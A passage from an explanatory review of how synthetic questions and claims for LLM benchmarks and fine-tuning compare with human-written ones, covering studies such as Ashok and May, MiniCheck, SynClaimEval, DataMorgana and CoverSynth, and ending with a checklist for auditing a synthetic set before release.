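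Wide gaps between models can therefore produce a high correlation even if the test can't separate the top two. In Bommarito's experiment, the correlation between the rankings for subject and for genre was 0.450 for the first nine models, which were all small, and 0.815 for the full set of 24. The rankings from Xu and colleagues' three models differed on which of the three was best, but all put three weaker open models in the same order.

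Adding questions reduces random error but not the advantage a model has on questions it wrote. When Yuan and colleagues increased the number of questions per topic from 50 to 200, the average advantage in a simple mix of questions from several models stayed at 0.021. Increasing the number of models writing questions from three to seven, with the total number of questions unchanged, cut the advantage from 0.031 to 0.008. The correlation with human test scores rose from 0.909 to 0.937.

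Mixing questions from several generators doesn't guarantee the best test. Majurski and Matuszek's mixed set did slightly worse than the set from Llama-4-Maverick alone, though better than most single-generator sets. They advise checking each generator against human questions before adding it to the mix. A developer who can't do this can at least check whether models score near 100%, which doesn't require human questions for comparison.

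That check needs repeating as models improve, because questions that separated the models of 2025 may be too easy for those of late 2026. Majurski and Matuszek consider their method unsuitable for ranking the strongest models.

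## Training on synthetic questions and claims

A generated benchmark can be useful as long as it ranks models correctly. Synthetic items used for training must meet a higher standard, because a model learns whatever patterns they contain and applies them to questions and claims written by people.

Ashok and May measured this by replacing human-written items with synthetic ones in steps, from none to all, while keeping the training set the same size. For each mixture, they fine-tuned (trained further on one task) Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They always tested it on human-written items from the same dataset.

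### Most of the loss comes at the end

The table gives average BLEU scores for the four question datasets. Here BLEU compares a model's answer with the recorded answer, not an item with its evidence text.

| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairytaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

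In CoQA, FairytaleQA and QAConv, between 87% and 93% of the total loss came from replacing the last tenth of the human items. In ROPES, the model with 90% synthetic data did better than the one with only human data, probably by chance. Ashok and May describe the same pattern for the four claim datasets. (An October 2024 version of their paper labels the third row QAConv, so the NarrativeQA label elsewhere is probably a slip.)

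They then looked more closely at the last few percent, using 5,000 training items and three runs per mixture. For SciFact, which is much smaller, they used 500. These are the average BLEU scores for the question datasets:

| Dataset | 250 human items | 125 human items | No human items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 30.3 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| FairytaleQA | 38.8 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| QAConv | 37.2 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
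| ROPES | 68.7 | 69.5 | 59.6 |

The mixture with 125 human items beat the purely synthetic one in all 12 runs, by an average of 2 points on QAConv and 19 on CoQA. Another 125 human items added less than 2 points on FairytaleQA and nothing on the other three datasets.

This helps explain the sudden drop at 90%. When 90% of 5,000 training items are synthetic, 500 are still written by people, and most of the benefit of human data seems to come from the first hundred or so items. Models usually learn fastest from the first examples of anything new. A chart that runs from all human to all synthetic data compresses these early gains into its last few percent, so they appear as a sudden drop.

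The purely synthetic sets also relied on some human work, because every prompt included three human examples and an evidence text that people had already selected. For claims, all three examples had the label that the prompt specified. Ashok and May acknowledge that a developer starting from scratch might have only three fixed examples and not know what share of claims should be true. That developer's purely synthetic set could be worse than theirs.

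The pattern held when they fine-tuned Mistral 7B instead of Llama, when they generated the data with GPT-4-Turbo instead of GPT-3.5, and when the prompts included worked reasoning. It also held with 3,000 training items, but with 1,000 the results were noisier and the pattern reversed in a few runs. The size of the drop could easily differ with a newer generator, even if some human data still helps.

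### What 200 human items are worth

To put a price on human data, Ashok and May trained models on purely synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to their scores:

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$$

Here *x* is the number of synthetic items and *y* is the model's score. They then added 200 human items to a synthetic set, measured the new score *y\**, and used the curve to find how many synthetic items would give the same score:

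$$x^* = \exp\left(\frac{y^* - a_0}{a_1}\right)$$

On WANLI, matching the effect of the 200 human items took more than 17,000 additional synthetic items, or about 85 for each human item. On FEVER, adding 200 human claims to 3,000 synthetic ones brought accuracy to 89.25%. Reaching the same accuracy with only synthetic claims took at least 2,000 more of them, or 10 for each human claim. For FairytaleQA, the average estimate was 280,000 additional synthetic questions, or 1,400 for each human question.

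The range is so wide partly because the formula is very sensitive to small errors. If the human items lift the score Δ points above the curve, the equivalent synthetic set is exp(Δ/*a*₁) times the size of the original. For example, if there are 3,000 synthetic items to start with, *a*₁ is 2 points and the measured gain from the human items is 4 points, the formula gives about 19,200 additional synthetic items. Measurement errors of one point are common in fine-tuning, and the answer would be about 10,400 if the true gain were 3 points and about 33,500 if it were 5.

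The logarithmic curve also rises forever, but real scores level off, as they did on FEVER. The estimate for FairytaleQA is far larger than any training set Ashok and May used, and they don't take it literally. They see it as a sign that human data may sometimes give a model something that no amount of synthetic data would.

Their conclusion about price is printed the wrong way round. According to the paper, human annotation is the better buy for WANLI if a synthetic item costs more than 73 times as much as a human one. At that price nobody would need an experiment, since human items would be cheaper even one for one. The correct condition follows from comparing the two bills. If a human item costs *h*, a synthetic item costs *s*, and *N* synthetic items match 200 human ones, human items are the better buy when

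$$200\,h < N s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{h}{s} < \frac{N}{200}$$

So human annotation pays off if a human item costs *less* than 73 times as much as a synthetic one. With synthetic items at one cent each, that would be up to 73 cents per human item. (The figure of 17,000 would give 85 instead of 73, a small difference given how rough the estimate is.)

This calculation covers only the price per item. A developer who buys 200 human items also has to write guidelines, recruit workers and check their work, and these costs don't shrink much for a small order. Generating 17,000 more synthetic items requires either many more evidence texts or many more items per text, and the second option would make duplicates more likely.

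### Do wordier answers explain the drop?

GPT-3.5's items differed from the human ones in length, copying and evidence position. The replacement experiment doesn't show whether any of these differences caused the loss, because all of them changed together whenever a synthetic item replaced a human one.

Answer length is the easiest explanation to check. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the recorded one. If the recorded answer is "red", a model that answers "The bird was red" gets no credit. A model trained on GPT-3.5's longer answers could therefore score lower even if its answers are right just as often.

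Ashok and May report several other measures that help to test this. The table shows how they changed between 90% and 100% synthetic data:

| Measure | CoQA | QAConv | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 36.2 → 13.6 | 29.0 → 23.5 | 70.6 → 60.8 |
| String inclusion | 50.2 → 26.0 | 36.0 → 34.3 | 71.5 → 63.9 |
| Reverse string inclusion | 58.2 → 58.2 | 49.9 → 41.0 | 71.8 → 61.2 |
| BERTScore | 85.4 → 52.8 | 89.0 → 87.2 | 96.8 → 95.3 |

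FairytaleQA is missing because its exact-match score was zero for every mixture, including the all-human one. Its BLEU scores were near 40, so the zeros probably come from a formatting mismatch, such as a full stop at the end of every recorded answer.

In the CoQA column, exact match fell sharply but reverse string inclusion did not change. The paper doesn't define its two inclusion measures, but one must count outputs that contain the recorded answer, and the other must count outputs contained in it. If the reverse measure is the first kind, the purely synthetic model gave the right answer as often as before, but with more words around it.

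The BERTScore, which uses BERT to compare two texts by meaning, makes this unlikely. A correct answer with a few extra words should still score fairly well. The purely synthetic FairytaleQA model scored 88.4, although none of its answers was an exact match. But the standard software gives an empty output a score of 0. The table shows a mean of 52.8 for CoQA, which is what the model would score if 40% of its outputs were empty and the rest averaged 88.

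Empty outputs would also explain the unchanged inclusion score if the reverse measure counts outputs contained in the recorded answer, because most programming languages treat an empty string as part of every other string. The 40% of empty outputs and the 13.6% of exact matches would then account for nearly all of the 58.2%. The CoQA model may therefore often have answered with nothing or almost nothing, rather than too wordily, but confirming this would require seeing the outputs.

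Unstable training may have caused part of the problem. In the runs with 5,000 items, CoQA's BERTScore was also very low for some mixtures with human data, at 59.4 in one run with 250 human items and 56.8 in one with 125. Ashok and May trained the question models with a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.00001 for the claim models. The learning rate sets how much a model changes at each step, and a very high one can make training erratic. They tried different numbers of training rounds on small samples but didn't search extensively for good settings. So although CoQA has the largest drop, it is probably the least informative about synthetic data.

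QAConv fits the answer-length explanation better. When the last human items were removed, exact match fell by 5.5 points but string inclusion fell by only 1.7. The CoQA figures suggest that string inclusion counts outputs that contain the recorded answer. If so, about 70% of the loss in exact match came from outputs that gave the recorded answer plus other text.

On ROPES, by contrast, most of the drop in exact match seems to come from wrong answers. Exact match fell by 9.7 points and inclusion by 7.6, so extra words can explain only about 2 points of the drop.

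In claim verification the model outputs only a label, so answer length can't explain the loss. Some of the synthetic claims may have wrong labels, which is a risk whenever the prompt specifies the label in advance. Copying could also contribute. If true synthetic claims repeat more of the evidence text than false ones do, a model can learn that shared wording means "supported" and then fail on human claims that paraphrase the evidence. A small number of human claims might be enough to prevent this, which would fit the effect of the 125 items.

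A developer could fairly easily test these explanations separately by shortening the synthetic answers, correcting the labels or rewriting the true claims in different words, and training a new model after each change. Ashok and May instead compared the errors of models trained on all-human and all-synthetic data, and found no clear pattern in the test items the models got wrong.

### Training and test items from the same dataset

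Human training items might also have an unfair advantage because they come from the same dataset as the test items, with the same instructions and often the same writers. If FEVER's writers tend to use a certain word in false claims, a model trained on their claims can use that word as a clue in the test, but a model trained on GPT-3.5's claims can't.

Ashok and May acknowledge this limitation and leave tests on new human-written items to future work, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit is specific to one dataset. Testing the same models on datasets they weren't trained on would help. If the models trained on human-written items still did better, they must have learned more than the quirks of one dataset. Even then, the advantage could come from quirks that many human-written datasets share, such as the use of negation in false statements.

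Such a test could also help to explain the sharp drop at the end. The first human items may mostly teach a model the conventions of a particular dataset, such as how long an answer should be or how strictly to treat an unsupported detail. In that case, the drop should shrink or disappear on unfamiliar datasets. Collecting 125 human items would then be a cheap way to adapt a model to a known task, but might do little for other tasks.

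### MiniCheck: claims that need two sentences

Ashok and May's short prompt did not discourage copying or require more than one sentence of evidence. Other researchers have designed their generation processes to avoid these weaknesses.

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), an influential early example, trains a small fact-checking model to check every fact in a claim and combine evidence from several sentences. To teach this, it builds training items that can't be solved by finding one matching sentence.

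One of the two methods starts with about 400 human-written claims from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 splits each claim into separate facts, and for each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For the fact that a town hall opened in 1891, the sentences might be "The lighthouse opened in 1871" and "The town hall opened twenty years after the lighthouse." GPT-4 then writes a document that restates all the sentences in its own words without stating the conclusion. To produce a document that doesn't support the claim, it writes the document again without one of the sentences.

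GPT-4 also checks whether the fact has lost its support. In 53% of cases, the new document still supported the claim and would have had the wrong label, so the researchers discarded it.

The other method starts with about 300 news articles. GPT-4 summarizes each third of an article in one sentence, which becomes a claim. The researchers then remove one sentence at a time from the text and have GPT-4 check whether the rest still supports the claim. They also pair each claim with the other two thirds of the article, where the same information may appear in different words.

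Both methods reuse a claim with several documents, some of which support it and some of which don't, so the 14,000 training items contain only about 3,400 different claims. This reuse makes it harder for a model to predict the label from the claim's wording, although the labels for a given claim may not be balanced.

*MiniCheck* combined these items with 21,000 from ANLI, a dataset of statements that people wrote to fool a model. It fine-tuned Flan-T5, a model with 770 million parameters, on the combined set. It then tested the model on ten human-labelled datasets and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones.

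| Model and training data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 75.3 |
| Flan-T5, both synthetic sets and 21,000 ANLI items | 74.7 |
| The same without the items built from claims | 72.7 |
| The same without the items built from articles | 71.5 |
| AlignScore, an earlier checker with 4.7 million training items | 70.4 |
| Flan-T5, full ANLI (163,000 items) | 61.4 |
| Flan-T5, 21,000 ANLI items only | 59.9 |

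The small model nearly matched the GPT-4 of that time at less than 1/400 of the cost. Training on 14,000 synthetic items added almost 15 points, while training on about 140,000 more human-written items added only 1.5.

This seems to contradict Ashok and May, who found human items more valuable, but their human training data matched the test exactly. The human data in *MiniCheck* came from ANLI, which consists of short passages with statements written to be tricky, whereas the tests mostly use claims about longer documents. Language models also wrote most of the test claims, which may have given the synthetic training claims an advantage. Human authorship apparently matters less than how closely the training items match the task.

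How the data was generated mattered, as well as which model generated it. *MiniCheck* also tested simpler synthetic sets, made, for example, by prompting GPT-4 directly for documents that required reasoning over several sentences. Models trained on these sets did much worse on held-out items from the full process, and one scored below chance. The comparison favours the full process, which also produced the test items, but it suggests that prompting a generator for items that require such reasoning won't reliably produce them.

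Three of the researchers labelled 40 items from each method and then agreed on the correct answers. The automatic labels matched those answers 80% of the time for one method and 78% for the other, while individual researchers' labels matched 85% and 88% of the time. A training set can evidently be useful with about a fifth of its labels in doubt, particularly when many of the disputed items are borderline, but a benchmark with that many doubtful labels would be much harder to defend.

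### Longer documents and more complex claims

*MiniCheck*'s synthetic documents average fewer than 200 words. In *SynClaimEval*, Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) studied documents many thousands of words long. They took 600 scientific papers, government reports, meeting transcripts and stories, and had GPT-4o summarize each in up to 1,000 words, then write claims from the summary. For training, they paired the claims with the original long documents.

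Elaraby and Maheswari generate claims from a summary of the document, an approach they adopted from *CLIPPER* (2025), by Pham, Chang and Iyyer, who used it mainly for narrative texts. Working from a summary is cheaper than using the full text, and Elaraby and Maheswari report that it produces less noisy claims. It should also reduce copying from the document, because the generator is given the summary instead of the original text. However, the claims can only cover what the summary includes, so if it overrepresents the start of a long report, the training items will too.

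Elaraby and Maheswari compared three ways to write claims. The first and simplest was a direct prompt. In the second, GPT-4o extracted relations between people, organizations or things, then wrote a claim from a chain of up to three relations. In the third, it extracted an argument and wrote a claim that combined a conclusion with a reason for or against it. False claims either added a detail that the document doesn't mention or contradicted the document. Annotators checked 540 of the directly prompted claims and agreed with at least 97% of the labels of each type.

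The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 synthetic items. For the main comparison, they cut the training documents off at about 16,000 tokens. The table gives F1 scores on their own synthetic test and two existing ones: UniSumEval, which contains sentences from model-written summaries, and FinDVer, which contains claims about long financial reports.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Own synthetic test | UniSumEval | FinDVer |
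|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Direct prompt, false claims with added details only | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Direct prompt, both kinds of false claim | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Human-written ANLI items | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Mixture of all three kinds of synthetic claim | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Synthetic mixture and ANLI | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

On FinDVer, training on both human and synthetic items gave the best result, which agrees with Ashok and May. But the test has only 700 claims, so each score has a standard error of nearly two points. The 2-point gain from adding ANLI to the synthetic mixture could therefore be due to chance, though the 10-point gain over the untrained model is convincing. On UniSumEval, models trained on any mixture that included ANLI or all three kinds of claim scored slightly lower than the untrained model.

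Training on the direct-prompt items lowered the FinDVer score by 5 points when every false claim contained an added detail, but raised it by 3 points when the false claims also included contradictions. In the first case, the model may have learned to look for additions and overlook changed facts. This is a narrower version of the label leakage problem, because a model trained on one kind of false claim can learn to detect that kind instead of checking whether claims are true.

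Qwen2.5 7B started out better and gained much less. Every synthetic set raised its UniSumEval score from 0.67 to 0.69 or 0.70, but lowered its score on the synthetic test from 0.86 to between 0.79 and 0.82, and on FinDVer from 0.66 to between 0.60 and 0.62. Even after its best training, Llama was slightly behind Qwen before this training on FinDVer, and well behind GPT-4o at 0.81. The same 4,000 items can therefore help a weak model but lower some of a stronger model's scores, so a developer can't assume that a synthetic set that helped one model will help its successor.

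Elaraby and Maheswari also found that Llama explained its decisions better after training on synthetic data, especially with claims built from arguments. However, GPT-4o both judged the explanations and wrote the training data, so it may have rated explanations in its own style higher.

### When the evidence is synthetic too

The methods described so far all start with some human-written text, but *SYNTHVERIFY* (Zhao and Flanigan, 2025) generates all its text with an LLM. The LLM lists subject areas in which claims are hard to check, such as climate science or political news, and a filter removes near-duplicates. For each area, the LLM plans and writes a short evidence document. It then picks several aspects of the document, such as timing or causes, and for each one writes a claim that the document supports.

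To make a refuted claim, the LLM changes a name, date, relationship or property in a supported one. To make a "not enough info" claim, it replaces a precise detail with vaguer language. Zhao and Flanigan report that training on the resulting items improved accuracy across several specialized subjects, with one gain of 20.1 points for Llama 3 8B.

The vague claims are a weak point in this design. In the paper's example, the claim that a study shows a 70% reduction in hospitalization is changed to say that the study "suggests a significant reduction". Evidence of a 70% reduction would normally support the vaguer claim, so the new label looks wrong. If many such claims contain words like "suggests", a model could also learn to predict the label from the wording. Three researchers checked 50 items, and the automatic labels matched their majority judgment on about 80% of them, close to the rate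 in *MiniCheck*.

With synthetic evidence, developers can train models on subjects for which they have no documents. But they lose the varied, natural evidence texts that Ashok and May consider an important safeguard. Ashok and May point out that language models can deteriorate badly when they train on other models' text, and suggest that their own purely synthetic sets still worked reasonably well because the items were based on such natural texts.

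## Generators built to imitate human questions

In Ashok and May's experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote longer and more extractive questions than people did, even though every prompt included three human examples. Several newer systems guide the generator more closely, for instance by specifying who is asking, or by measuring copying and having the question rewritten. Few of their developers compared the results with a matched set of human questions, so what a system changed is often clearer than whether its questions became more like people's.

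### Specifying the question and the asker

*Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents DataMorgana, a tool for testing a chatbot on an organization's own documents. Whoever sets it up describes the expected questions in plain language by defining a set of categorizations. One categorization might be the asker's expertise, with the categories "novice" and "expert". Another might be phrasing, with categories such as a natural question of fewer than ten words or a string of search keywords. Each category has a probability.

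For every question, the program picks a random document and draws one category from each categorization. It then puts the document and the category descriptions into the prompt. The default settings have five categorizations, which allow 64 combinations. One of them determines whether the question should use the document's own terms or completely different ones, so it directly affects extractiveness.

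The program draws each category independently, but the categories may be correlated among real askers. If half the askers are novices and a quarter of the questions are search keywords, an eighth of the questions will be search keywords from novices, even if only experts search that way in real life. A user can avoid this by merging the two categorizations into one and giving each combination its own probability.

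Filice and colleagues compared DataMorgana with a plain prompt that was the same for every document. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both sets of questions and judged whether the document contained the answers. In the table, repetition is the share of questions that have four consecutive words in common with another question. Answerability is the judge's average score, from 0 to 1. Each pair lists the plain prompt first.

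| Documents | Repetition | Answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.53 → 0.14 | 0.96 → 0.86 |
| Coronavirus research papers | 0.92 → 0.37 | 0.98 → 0.89 |
| Government reports for staff | 0.99 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.95 |
| Government information for citizens | 0.98 → 0.67 | 0.96 → 0.82 |

The questions became much more varied but somewhat less answerable. Filice and colleagues suggest that the plain prompt produced more answerable questions because the model could choose a type of question that suited the document. With DataMorgana, the model may have to write an open-ended question about a document that contains only a few isolated facts.

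Greater variety doesn't show that the questions resemble human ones, and the diversity scores include no human set for comparison, even though biomedical experts had already written questions about the same coronavirus papers for a dataset called COVID-QA. Filice and colleagues do print small samples of human and generated questions. The eight human questions average 6.5 words, with a range of 3 to 11. DataMorgana's eight average 8.0, with a range of 6 to 10, and the three from the plain prompt average 19. DataMorgana's average is close to the human one partly because question length was set to under ten words for this example. Eight questions are too few to measure a spread reliably, but DataMorgana's narrower range agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for four other models.

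### Human queries as examples

MAPLE-Synth, the system used in *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?*, also puts human examples into the prompt, but it selects examples that resemble the query to be generated. It writes search queries for machine-learning papers from peer reviews and the discussion around them, not from the papers. GPT-5.4 summarizes the reviews and discussion as short points about a paper's motivation, method or results, then reduces a point to a brief statement of what someone might search for. The system finds the five most similar human queries of the same type and gives them to the generator as a guide to style.

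Only 11 of the 84 human queries concern motivation. The prompt for each generated motivation query includes nearly half of those 11 as examples, so the 224 finished motivation queries may reflect the writing habits of a few people.

After generation, an LLM compares each query with the paper's title and abstract. It tags a query as high-overlap if more than two of the query's key terms appear in the abstract. The filter removes these queries, which made up 36.1% of the total. This reduces copying from the abstract, but the filter doesn't check the rest of the paper. It also removes the queries that are easiest to answer with a keyword search of abstracts. Researchers often search with words from an abstract, so the remaining queries are probably harder than ordinary ones, especially for keyword-matching systems.

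To test realism, researchers who had published in machine learning saw pairs of queries without knowing the sources. They chose the one that somebody would be more likely to type into a search box for papers, or called it a tie. The 150 MAPLE-Synth queries were split evenly among the first three comparisons, and all five comparisons had 50 pairs:

| Comparison | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
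|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE-Synth and human | 12% | 78% | 10% |
| MAPLE-Synth and human-edited LLM | 30% | 58% | 12% |
| MAPLE-Synth and fully LLM-written | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Human and human-edited LLM | 26% | 60% | 14% |
| Human and fully LLM-written | 82% | 8% | 10% |

The close result against human queries is encouraging, but it rests on six wins and five losses. In the ties, the judges saw no clear difference in realism, but the two sets may still differ in length. MAPLE-Synth's queries average about 24 words, while the five human queries given as examples of the three query types average 17. Those five may not be typical, but the average for the whole human pool would be easy to calculate.

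The large win over fully LLM-written queries is weak evidence that the human examples helped, because the LLM-written queries came from another benchmark with a different purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written them as questions about single pages of papers. A question about a detail on one page would be an odd way to search for a paper, even if a person wrote it. Measuring what the examples contribute would require running MAPLE-Synth without them and comparing the two sets of queries.

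### Planning coverage of a document collection

*CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) aims to generate questions that cover a whole collection of documents. A model extracts the concepts in each passage, and the software groups related concepts into topics. It also infers several types of user from the documents. A planner then looks for passages that could support a question, alone or in combination, and a scheduler prioritizes documents with few questions so far.

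The quotations that support a draft's answer must appear word for word in the source. One LLM judges whether the assumed user would ask the question, and another looks for faults in the item. Drafts that still fail any of these checks after two repairs are rejected. The software also requests a rewrite if more than half of a question's words also appear in the passage, but failing this test alone doesn't exclude the question.

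The limit of one half isn't based on a human sample. In SQuAD, 53% of the words in human questions also occur in the passage. The two calculations may treat common words differently, but a similar rule could flag a large share of human questions.

CoverSynth's questions covered more topics than the human ones. In TechQA, a set of IBM support notes, 31% of topics had no human question and 18% had no generated one. In RepLiQA, a set of invented company policies, the figures were 57% and 2%, although there were 685 human questions and only 147 generated ones. But the comparison is biased against the human sets. Sharma, Shanker and colleagues built each collection from documents that the human questions cite, then added others until the additions made up 40% of the total. Any topic that appears only in the added documents counts as missed by the human writers, who may never have seen them.

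The results for evidence quality are more mixed. Claude Opus 5 tried to answer each question from the recorded quotations alone (sufficiency) and from three similar passages that were not part of the recorded evidence (uniqueness, where failing to answer counts as success). The researchers also removed one quotation at a time to see whether the model then failed (necessity). Generated questions come first in each pair:

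| Measure | EnterpriseRAG-Bench | TechQA | RepLiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
| Uniqueness | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.97 |
| Necessity | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.67 / – | 0.49 / – |

The generated sets did better on sufficiency in all three collections. The human sets did better on uniqueness in two. They also did better on necessity in the only collection that allows a comparison, since each human item in the other two has a single quotation. Several of these gaps are too small to mean much. The clearest human advantage is in uniqueness on RepLiQA, where the model could answer 10% of the generated questions from other passages, compared with 3% of the human ones.

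The necessity scores also suggest that many generated questions need less evidence than planned. When quotations were removed one at a time on RepLiQA, the model could still answer correctly in about half of the cases. Some of the quotations it didn't need may still help a search system find the passage with the answer, even if a reader who already has that passage can do without them.

CoverSynth isn't designed to match the difficulty of human questions. On RepLiQA, all nine search systems found every required document for 91% of the human questions but 12% of the generated ones. Most of the generated questions needed several documents, while each human question needed one. The generated set is therefore better for distinguishing between strong systems, but worse for estimating how often a system will succeed on questions like the human ones.

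### An audit of word overlap

A generator may copy even when its prompt forbids it, so its output has to be checked. Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIQ-IR*, checked the synthetic queries they used to train a search model. The model has to find texts by a property that their wording barely reveals, such as a tweet's implied stance on a war or the method behind a mathematical proof. For congressional hearings, the queries imitate somebody who vaguely remembers an exchange.

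Qwen3.6 27B first described the hidden property of a text and then wrote a query about it, with instructions to avoid names and distinctive words from the source. To check the result, Abdalla and colleagues removed common words and all words of three letters or fewer. They then calculated the share of the query's remaining words that also occur in the source, and the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of distinct words that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either.

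For comparison, they applied the same measures to the official queries of *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), the benchmark on which they tested the model. These queries come from the benchmark's own construction process, so the audit doesn't show how much people would copy. Synthetic queries come first in each pair:

| Task | Share of query words in the source | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.036 / 0.004 | 0.016 / 0.002 |
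| Mathematics | 0.097 / 0.081 | 0.070 / 0.066 |
| Writing style | 0.105 / 0.106 | 0.021 / 0.054 |
| Congressional hearings | 0.359 / 0.102 | 0.043 / 0.030 |

The hearings are the exception because more than a third of the words in their synthetic queries came from the source, three and a half times the share in the official ones. The generator mostly avoided names and years, which leaked in only 6.4% of cases, so the overlap is mainly ordinary vocabulary. Abdalla and colleagues call this overlap the weakest point of their process.

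The Jaccard scores would have hidden the problem because they depend on the lengths of the two texts. For example, if a passage has 150 different words, a query of 20 words that shares 7 of them has a word share of 0.35 and a Jaccard overlap of 7/163 = 0.043. A query of 60 words that shares 6 has a word share of 0.10 and a Jaccard overlap of 6/204 = 0.029. These invented figures are close to the measured ones, so the official queries may simply be longer.

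### Checking a synthetic set before release

A dataset builder can run similar checks with a modest sample of human questions. The procedure below assumes 200, with 100 for adjusting the generator and 100 for a final comparison. None of the 200 should appear as examples in the prompt.

The people whose questions are compared with the generator's should resemble the intended users and have the same task. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) shows how much this matters for an online marketplace. Queries from the marketplace's actual users averaged 4.8 words, and nearly half had one or two. Generated queries averaged 17.6 words, but they seemed only a little wordy next to the queries that people wrote for the study, which averaged 14.3. For questions about documents, people and the generator should also work from the same texts.

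The builder can compare the lengths of synthetic and human text without annotation, as Kucia and Gawlik point out. The comparison should cover the standard deviation as well as the mean, with questions and answers measured separately and claims separated by label. If the human lengths have a standard deviation of 6 words, a sample of 100 estimates the mean with a standard error of 0.6 words and the standard deviation with a standard error of about 0.4. The difference from a synthetic set with a standard deviation of 4 words would therefore be clear.

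It also helps to compare the whole distribution. *CASTLE* (2026), which tests five ways of generating search queries, does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a share *pᵢ* of the human questions and a share *qᵢ* of the synthetic ones fall into length group *i*, then

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose 40% of human questions have up to five words, 40% have six to twelve and 20% have more, while the synthetic shares are 10%, 80% and 10%. *D* is then 0.42, whereas it would be 0 if the distributions were identical. The formula fails if a length group contains human questions but no synthetic ones, so small samples need broad groups.

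The builder can measure overlap by calculating coverage, the measure from Grusky and colleagues, for every item and its evidence text. Long texts share many words with any question by chance, so the builder can also compare each question with a random other document from the collection to estimate how much overlap to expect without copying. The target should be the level in the human sample, since people also reuse some of a text's words.

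If an LLM marks the sentences that contain the evidence for each item, a person should check some of its choices. BLEU is a poor substitute because short questions can produce tied scores. With 100 human questions, dividing the text into five equal parts is enough. An even spread would put 20 questions in each part, and any count from 12 to 28 could easily be due to chance.

**Repair and check again.** Each repair can create a new problem:

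| Artifact | Repair | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Questions too long on average | Set a word limit | Missing context, and lengths bunched just below the limit |
| Lengths too similar | Draw a target length for each question from the human sample | Padding in long questions |
| Wording too close to the source | Request a rewrite in other words | Vague or unanswerable questions, or claims with wrong labels |
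| Wording too close to the source | Discard the items with the most overlap | Fewer items, and a harder test for keyword search |
| Evidence from too few parts of the text | Choose the section before generating | Questions about details that nobody would ask about |
| Too few kinds of question | Draw the question type and asker at random | Combinations that the document cannot support |

Matching the average length of human questions is the easiest fix and probably the most misleading. In the Danish encyclopedia study, Hussain and Nielbo had GPT-3.5 turn questions into keywords, which brought the average to 6.5 words, close to the 7.0 of real queries. But 94.8% of the rewritten queries were in keyword style, compared with 40.4% of the real ones. The real queries also included single words and full sentences, and applying one instruction to every question is unlikely to reproduce that mixture.

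Reducing overlap needs the most care. The prompt in *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026) forbids exact phrases from a document's title but still allows copying from the rest of the text. A stricter rule can change a question's meaning. For example, the earlier question "Why did the town replace the oil lamp with an electric light in 1911?" could be rewritten as "Why did the town change its lighting?", which copies less but could be about street lamps. A search system with thousands of documents may be unable to tell which lighting is meant, even though a reader with the passage can guess.

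Search can perform much worse when generated questions are worded differently from their documents. *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026) compared 517 generated questions worded similarly to their documents with 483 worded differently. Mean average precision was 0.557 for the first group and 0.201 for the second. Some of the drop may come from the system's failure to handle paraphrases, and some from questions that became too vague. The scores can't separate these causes, so a person would need to read a sample of the rewritten questions that the system failed on.

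An automatic filter can remove many of the unanswerable questions, but as Gill and colleagues suspected, making questions more valid may also make them easier. The builder should therefore record how several models score before and after filtering. The builder should then repeat all the measurements on the finished set, because the repairs affect one another. For example, shortening a question leaves less room for copied phrases, but rewording it to avoid the source's terms often makes it longer.
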